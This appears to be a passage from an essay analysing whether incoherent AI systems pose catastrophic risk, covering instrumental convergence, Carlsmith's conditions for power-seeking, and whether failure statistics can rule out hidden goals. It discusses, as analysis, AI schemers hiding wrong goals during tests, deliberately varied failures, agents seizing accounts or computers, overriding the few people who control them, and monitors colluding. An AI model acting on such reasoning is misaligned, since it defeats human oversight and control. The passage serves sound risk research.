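Still, Heylighen is right that several values can check one another. In the studies of stated preferences, a new writing task changed how models traded one outcome for another, which also makes it harder to assume that a language model has the same priorities in every context. How much a mixture of values reduces the danger depends on whether the values that favour people still influence an agent's choices when it has a chance to gain power.

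### What the goal is

The conflict premise is about what the agent wants, and the agent's degree of coherence does not determine that. For example, a terminally coherent agent could want humans to flourish.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark 2026) argues that even this agent might come into conflict with human control. An agent whose goal is human welfare would defeat its own purpose by killing everyone. But only a few people may have the power to override it, and interfering with them would barely reduce the total welfare of humanity. If ten people out of eight billion hold that power, making all ten completely miserable would reduce the total by about one part in 800 million. If the agent expected to do even slightly more good without their interference, that gain would outweigh the loss.

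Clark's argument requires more than a steady aim. The agent must also regard its goal, and its own competence in pursuing it, as settled, because an agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason to leave them in control. The argument also assumes complete preferences, so as Clark notes, it doesn't apply to agents with the preferential gaps that Thornley has proposed building in to make them accept shutdown.

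### From a terminal goal to power

Bostrom lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. But to pursue them as means, an agent with a steady terminal goal must also recognise that they would help, and act accordingly. For example, an agent could want to calculate decimals of pi for a thousand years without ever thinking of getting another computer. The convergence premise therefore requires a degree of fit between the agent's terminal and instrumental levels.

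Language model agents may instead learn to associate a subgoal with success, like the agent that was still drawn to a useless key. Such an agent might seek power where its training had linked power with success, and ignore it elsewhere. We would need to know its training history to predict what it would do, but the convergence premise is supposed to hold for agents we know very little about.

Even for an agent that reasons well, a subgoal has to be worth its cost. Bostrom acknowledges that agents without cheap ways of gaining or using resources may do better not to invest in them. The other things an agent wants matter as well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. Suppose an agent in the web shop wants fast pages and also wants the owner's approval. Seizing the hosting account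 would raise its chance of fast pages from 0.5 to 0.9 but reduce its chance of approval from 0.9 to 0.1. If fast pages are worth 1 to the agent and approval is worth w, seizing the account changes its expected utility by

0.4 − 0.8w,

which is positive only if w is below 0.5. The agent could have perfectly consistent goals and derive its subgoals from them faultlessly, and still leave the account alone.

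"Helps" is ambiguous. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more probable, for example, we need to specify what it is more probable than. Seizing the account might make fast pages more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than rewriting the database queries would.

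#### Most goals and one agent

Turner and colleagues gave the convergence premise a mathematical form in 2021. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. For example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among four others. If each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, staying on is the best choice in four cases out of five.

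The count assumes that the agent has a goal and picks the best option for it, so its result depends on terminal coherence and fit. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what holds for most of the value functions an agent might have had tells us little about how it will behave with the one it has. In the example, an agent that most prefers the outcome following shutdown will accept shutdown, however rare such agents are. The paper also objects that Turner and colleagues argue only for shutdown avoidance, and an agent can avoid shutdown without pursuing its goal to the point of catastrophe.

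Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to study an agent called Sia, whose desires are picked at random. As Clark summarises the results, instrumental rationality biases Sia towards some choices but doesn't guarantee them. She tends to preserve her desires and to prefer choices that leave her with more choices later. Gallow found no such bias towards survival, and he concludes that we shouldn't think her more likely than not to choose what promotes it. A critic complained that his models leave out the actions on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that his results cover every decision Sia might face, including sequences of decisions, and not just one model.

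These results support a weaker convergence premise. Desires picked at random are also a poor guide to what companies will build, because training selects an agent's goals, and this selection could make power-seeking more or less likely than the average over all possible goals. Whether an agent will seek power therefore depends on its particular goals and circumstances, as well as on how steady its aim is.

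### Competence requires changes of plan

The competence premise requires the agent to change its plans. Suppose a scheme has 20 steps, and the agent's first method for each step works 90 per cent of the time. An agent that gives up at the first failure has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, chance of completing the scheme. An agent that can try a second method at each step, equally reliable and independent of the first, succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time and completes the scheme about 82 per cent of the time. It changes its method about twice per scheme on average.

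Bostrom says we could predict which instrumental values a superintelligence would pursue but not its specific actions, since it might find plans that wouldn't occur to us. He also describes an agent whose final goal is to calculate decimals of pi. It cooperates with people as long as this leads to more decimals, and turns against them when it expects destroying them to yield more. An observer of its plans would see a complete reversal, although its final goal had not changed.

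Evidence that AI systems often change their plans is therefore not enough to refute the risk argument. It would count against the competence premise if the changes were unrelated to what the system had learned, or if they wasted its work. Agent B's changes were like that. Even if B wanted fast pages all week, an agent that restores every image it compresses could not carry out a plan to overthrow a government. So the risk argument needs more than terminal coherence. The steps of a scheme also have to fit together, and the agent has to keep to its plans long enough to finish them.

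How coherent an agent's actions must be to pose a risk depends on how capable the agent is. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that the capability an agent applies to its objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. On an invented scale, an agent with a capability of 100 that uses 80 per cent of it coherently applies 80 units, while one with a capability of 1,000 that uses only 20 per cent coherently applies 200. A participant in the discussion of *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* similarly argues that a more intelligent but less coherent agent might still permanently disempower a less intelligent one. The more intelligent agent could spend effort on becoming more coherent, but it might get more of what it wants by tolerating the inefficiency. The participant expects this to be less true of agents with unlimited ambitions, which would gain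 more from becoming coherent first.

The multiplication works only if the uncoordinated effort is merely wasted. If that effort damages what the rest of the agent has achieved, as B's did, greater capability could make things worse.

### Inconsistent failure as evidence against a fixed wrong goal

Changes of plan within a run are weak evidence about the steady-aim premise, but variation between runs might be stronger evidence. A participant in the same LessWrong discussion makes the best case for this, starting from a claim that many people worried about AI accept. As systems improve, their abilities may generalise to new situations better than the aims that people tried to give them. The result would be a system that competently pursues the wrong aim.

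A capable system with a fixed wrong goal should fail consistently. It knows which action best serves its goal, so it should take that action every time, unless acting at random would serve the goal equally well. The participant gives the example of a program that learned to play a video game in which the player collects a coin. The program had learned to move right instead, and it did so reliably even when the coin was elsewhere. A system that has the right aim but makes mistakes has no comparable reason to make the same mistake each time. If capable systems have high error-incoherence, meaning that they mostly fail in inconsistent ways, that is some evidence against their having a fixed wrong goal.

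One could reply that a system might pick a wrong goal at random in each run and then pursue it competently. The participant thinks this would be unstable, because a system that retains so little information about its goal between runs may also lose track of the goal within a long run, choose another the next day and make no progress.

RobertM, who wrote the post under discussion, objects that the inference leaves out deceptive schemers, systems with a wrong goal that behave well during tests because they expect to achieve more by waiting. They would look friendly and "incoherent" while researchers measured them. Sohl-Dickstein himself warned in 2023 that a supercoherent system with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the difference between its objective and human interests mattered.

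RobertM isn't sure the evidence should even lower his estimate for other kinds of misaligned superintelligence, which he hadn't thought very likely. The participant replies that there are reasons to expect low variance from schemers too, but none to expect it from systems that merely make mistakes. On this view, the evidence applies to misaligned superintelligence in general, so RobertM should either show that it is irrelevant or lower his estimate of the whole risk.

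In an invented example, an observer starts by giving a 10 per cent probability to a system having an open wrong goal, which affects its answers in tests, 10 per cent to a hidden one, which doesn't, and 80 per cent to no fixed wrong goal. When a system with an open wrong goal fails a question, its wrong answers differ between runs 10 per cent of the time. For the other two kinds of system, the figure is 60 per cent. The observer then sees 100 independent failures, and the wrong answers differ between runs in 60 of them. This practically rules out an open wrong goal, so the total probability of a wrong goal falls from 20 to 11 per cent. More tests of the same kind can't lower it further, because a system with a hidden wrong goal fails them in the same way as a system with no fixed wrong goal.

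Suppose the participant is right and schemers are a little more consistent, with failures that differ between runs only 50 per cent of the time. The same 100 failures would then reduce the total probability of a wrong goal to below 2 per cent.

Inconsistent failures are evidence against scheming only if a schemer would fail differently from an honest system, and on most published tests it is hard to see why it would. A schemer that is trying to seem helpful has every reason to answer a chemistry question correctly. It will get the question wrong only when it can't work out the answer, and its guesses should then vary like those of any other system with the same gaps in its knowledge. If it does fail on purpose, it can vary its answers to make the failure look accidental. Inconsistent failure is therefore evidence against a fixed wrong goal that would have affected the answers in the test,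 but much weaker evidence against a goal that gives the system a reason to do well until the test is over.

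## Risk arguments that do not need a fixed ultimate aim

Some arguments for catastrophic risk would still apply even if researchers became sure that future AI systems would have no fixed wrong goal. A system can do great harm even if its terminal goals keep changing, or if it pursues a goal for only one afternoon. These arguments do not depend on a fixed goal, but they require stronger assumptions about how powerful the system is or how long the results of its work last.

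### People and amoebas

When Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess hypothesis in 2023, one critic answered with a parody about whether people threaten amoebas. In the parody, a person whose employer wants more food might kill every amoeba with soap and bleach and cover the Earth in crops, but the amoebas are supposedly safe because people are much less coherent than amoebas. The absurd conclusion suggests that an agent can be dangerous even if it is incoherent.

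One critic's examples suggest that coherence doesn't determine how much power an agent has. People kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink, and the critic has accidentally broken thermostats that behaved with perfect consistency. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence in Sohl-Dickstein's survey, but it still passes laws that people have to obey.

This argument does not require terminal coherence, only a large gap in power and some activity that harms the weaker party, on purpose or as a side effect. The bleach kills the amoebas even if the person using it wants something quite different next year.

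The critic adds that rare disasters get bigger as an agent's power grows, and compares this to insurance. If each policy's loss varies independently with a standard deviation of 1,000 euros, the total loss on n policies has a standard deviation of 1,000 × √n euros. Going from 100 policies to 10,000 raises this from 10,000 euros to 100,000, though it becomes ten times smaller relative to the total loss. Similarly, a powerful agent's stray actions could be a smaller share of everything it does and still cause more damage.

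The parody is a little unfair to Sohl-Dickstein. He argued that superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal is unlikely, not that a more coherent party is safe from a stronger one. In the same post, he lists other ways AI could end humanity that seem at least as plausible to him, such as a world war in which every side uses AI to aim weapons of mass destruction at civilians.

Harming members of a group is also different from defeating the group. People kill countless amoebas, yet amoebas thrive in ponds and probably in people. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes the related point that elephants are far cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. She adds that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The amoeba argument assumes a gap in power, so anyone who applies it to AI has to show that greater intelligence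 would produce such a gap.

A much stronger agent that wanted the land, food and energy humans need could endanger them even if its reasons changed every month. People have driven many animal species to extinction by clearing their land, without any lasting aim of wiping them out. Amoebas survive partly because they need so little of what people want, so comparing humans to amoebas may understate the risk.

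### Capability multiplied by coherence

Low coherence might still reduce the danger, but showing that smarter systems are less coherent is not enough to show that they are less dangerous. The effect depends on how quickly coherence falls as capability rises. Sohl-Dickstein calculates effective capability by multiplying capability by the share used coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that uses half of them coherently therefore applies 10 × 0.5 = 5, and one with 100 units that uses a fifth applies 100 × 0.2 = 20. He grants that an agent could become less coherent and more effective in this way. A tenfold rise in capability would make an agent less effective only if its coherent share fell to less than a tenth of what it was. More generally, if the share falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ as capability C rises, effective capability is proportional to C¹⁻ᵃ, which keeps growing unless a is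 at least 1. In the example, a is about 0.4.

The product is too high if stray effort does damage. If each stray unit undoes r units of useful work, the agents achieve 5 − 5r and 20 − 80r units. Both achieve 4 units when r = 0.2. Above that, the more capable agent achieves less than the other, and when r exceeds 0.25 it undoes more useful work than it does.

A researcher would therefore have to measure an agent's capability, the coherent share of its effort, and the damage done by its stray effort. The first two are hard to separate. The critic who used the amoeba example asks how anyone could estimate an agent's power without already counting its difficulty in being coherent. If a company rates an agent by the tasks it completes, the rating already reflects the hours the agent wasted, and multiplying by the coherent share would count that wasted time twice.

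Sohl-Dickstein suggests ways to measure coherence more objectively. For a machine learning model, a researcher could check whether performance holds up when the wording of the task or the random seed changes slightly. For an organisation, the researcher could find the resource that limits it, such as money or staff, and estimate how much of it is spent on things unrelated to its mission. He concedes that this takes judgment, for example about whether time spent on fundraising counts towards the mission. The same method would work for the web shop, where the limiting resource is five days of work. Agent B spent all five on changes that it later removed or left unfinished. Agent A spent hours on measurement that did not change the site, but it would be wrong to count those hours as wasted.

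Measuring effective capability, the product of intelligence and coherence, may be simpler than measuring each factor separately, and Sohl-Dickstein says we can and should measure it experimentally. Another commenter on his proposal would replace "intelligence" with this product in the classic risk arguments. The commenter thinks the arguments would still hold, because training and the market both select for the product. An agent too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle to compete for customers.

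Nobody knows how large the product has to be. Grace points out that some amount of goal-directedness is enough for disaster and some amount isn't, and that the boundary is an empirical matter. She also warns against comparing an AI with one person. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An agent four times as effective as a single scientist would still be far less capable than an organised society with its own AI tools.

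### Goals that last as long as the job

Since a goal needs to last only as long as the scheme it serves, a temporary one may be enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out what an AI would need before it sought power in ways that people didn't intend. It must plan, using a model of the world good enough to show it how power could help, and it must care at least a little about some outcome in that world. Two further conditions concern time:

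- *Adequate execution coherence.* The AI carries out the plan it chose, and doesn't abandon or undermine it for other priorities. People often fail here, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't.
- *Adequate time horizon.* The AI cares about consequences far enough ahead to gain the power and then use it.

Neither condition includes having a permanent goal. Carlsmith adds that the AI needn't value the outcome for its own sake, so a subgoal would be enough. He doesn't assume that the AI's objectives are simple or the same in every situation.

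Grace replies that brief goals give little reason to seek power. A player who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. She notes that people plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so companies may have little reason to train AI systems to pursue very distant goals. Carlsmith largely agrees. Extra computers might help an agent with a coding task, but if the task is due in ten minutes, the agent may not have time to hack into them. He thinks many useful tasks are too short to reward gathering resources on a large scale, but helping a company grow over five years may be long enough.

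How short is short enough depends on the agent. Suppose a job has T minutes left, seizing extra computers takes a minutes, and the agent then works m times as fast. Seizing them gets more done if

m(T − a) > T, which means T > a · m / (m − 1).

If seizing the computers takes 30 minutes and makes the agent four times as fast, the agent finishes sooner by seizing them only when more than 40 minutes of work remain, so it would gain nothing on the ten-minute coding task. But an agent that could seize them in 3 minutes would gain on any job longer than 4 minutes, so a deadline might not restrain later agents even if it restrains today's.

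This calculation also assumes that the agent gains from doing more. An agent that can finish on time anyway has no use for the extra speed. Carlsmith therefore has the AI compare its best power-seeking option with its best alternative, taking into account the chance of failure and anything it would dislike doing along the way, much as an employee might when considering whether to hack the payroll system. Much of the classic literature could omit this comparison because it concerned an AI so powerful that it could take over easily, so even a slight advantage would be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith considers it plausible that an AI will gain such power but hopes we can prevent it.

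#### Systems that push towards a goal without planning for it

Grace also objects that useful systems may not be full planners. She uses *pseudo-agent* for a machine that pushes towards a goal without consistently maximising a utility function. Exact maximisation takes too much computation for any physical system, so people are pseudo-agents too. A *weak* pseudo-agent makes an outcome more likely but doesn't look for new ways to bring it about. Her example is a household robot built from a vast number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would not try to improve itself or find strange new ways to tidy.

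Grace thinks buyers might prefer systems towards that end of the scale. A system that pursues its instructions by every available means will magnify any mistake in them, and employers often prefer predictable staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. She imagines AI systems that devise sensible business plans for Walmart but never consider building nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains.

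An ideal agent makes plans in pursuit of a steady aim. The tidying robot has a steady tendency but doesn't plan, while Carlsmith's planner may lack a steady aim. The argument from temporary goals applies only to the planner. The Walmart systems also plan, but they are harmless because their search leaves out certain plans. Carlsmith's argument likewise applies only if the search includes power-seeking options. The disagreement is therefore partly about what sort of system companies will build, and five-year business plans seem hard to automate with the kind of rules a robot uses to tidy hallways.

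### Resources that outlive the goal

When an agent's short-lived goal ends, the agent has no further use for the resources it seized and might give them up. Humans would then lose control permanently only if there were irreversible damage or if the agent used the same resources for a later goal. The second possibility leads to an argument in which the agent's terminal goals change but it keeps pursuing a subgoal they share.

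In a hypothetical example, an agent receives a new terminal goal every Monday. Eight in ten of these goals lead it to acquire one unit of resources, and the rest leave its stock unchanged. After 50 weeks its expected gain is 50 × 0.8 = 40 units, although none of its goals lasted more than a week. An observer who examined its terminal goals would call it incoherent, but examining its subgoals would show that it keeps accumulating resources.

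The result depends on what the other two goals in ten do. If each spends three units, the expected gain is

50 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3) = 10.

| What the other two in ten do | Expected gain after 50 weeks |
|---|---|
| Leave the stock alone | 40 |
| Spend three units | 10 |
| Spend four units | 0 |
| Give everything away | 4, if the agent began with nothing |

The middle rows assume that the agent began with enough to spend. Even with an expected gain of 10, it has about a 19 per cent chance of ending the year with less than it started with. In the last row, the expected stock levels off at four units however long the agent runs. A subgoal shared by 80 per cent of an agent's goals can thus lead to steady accumulation or to almost none.

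An agent that knows its goal will change on Monday may carry no resources into the new week. It has good reason to use them up first, since the next goal may put them to a quite different purpose. Or it could follow Bostrom's reasoning about protecting goals and spend them on preventing the change. If it succeeded, its goal would be fixed and the classic argument would apply to it again. Resources are more likely to build up if the agent doesn't foresee the change, or if they can be used without being used up, as an administrator's password can.

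*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises a different doubt by separating three claims that people tend to conflate. These are that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help the paper's author with many goals, but the author wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Wanting some power also doesn't imply wanting enough to disempower everyone else, since hardly anyone who likes being paid wants to rule the world.

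The weekly agent illustrates the gap. The example assumes that eight goals in ten lead it to acquire something, which it could do by earning wages. The forty units are dangerous only if they are enough to overpower people and doing so would serve some week's goal.

In the paper, GPT-4o was also told to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, explaining that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. This shows that the model understands the objection, but models' stated preferences have been a poor guide to what they pursue.

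Changing goals also make restraint less reliable if the agent's scruples change with them. If the agent gets a new goal each week, and one goal in a hundred comes without scruples, there is a 39 per cent chance of at least one week without scruples in 50 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The agent would have only that week to act, but it would start with whatever resources remained from earlier weeks.

### Industrial accidents

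Hägele and colleagues found that errors on long tasks are mostly inconsistent, but they don't conclude that incoherent AI is safe. They write that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Sohl-Dickstein made the same comparison to industrial accidents in 2023 and also mentioned misinformation. In later discussion, he called losing control of a collection of incoherent AIs, or "hot messes", worryingly plausible.

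An accident can kill many people, but it is a different risk from an agent that seeks power. The distracted AI isn't trying to stop anyone from shutting down the reactor or to hide what went wrong. If enough people survive the accident, they can learn from it and prevent another.

Mistakes and wrong goals also call for different remedies. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action by mistake once in every 1,000 actions, and a second agent must approve each action first. If the second agent also misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and its lapses are unrelated to the first agent's, a dangerous action gets through about once in a million actions. If one in 20 of the first agent's mistakes comes from a blind spot they share, a dangerous action gets through about once in 20,000. If both agents have the same wrong goal and the action serves it, the second may approve it every time. Carlsmith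 notes that how well aligned copies of one model are is likely to be highly correlated, and that an AI set to monitor another could collude with it.

Hägele and colleagues also conclude that if capable AI is more likely to be a hot mess than to optimise a wrong goal coherently, research on *reward hacking* and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training in a way the designers didn't intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed watering and learned to put a bucket over its head. This error is consistent, since a second agent trained in the same way would probably make it too. Hägele and colleagues stress that coherent pursuit of a poorly chosen training goal remains a problem.

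Sohl-Dickstein takes some comfort in thinking that incoherence will be obvious at every stage of development. This holds for frequent failures, but testing can miss rare ones. A company would need about three million test runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million runs, and a widely used system might reach that number in a day. He also suggests that we should worry more about the pursuit of a wrong goal if intelligence and coherence start to rise together.

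Precautions against different failures can conflict, which is a problem while no one can tell which failure to expect. Having more AI systems check one another's work, with the authority to step in, is a good defence against distraction. But it also gives more systems access to the controls, which increases the danger if they turn out to share a wrong goal.
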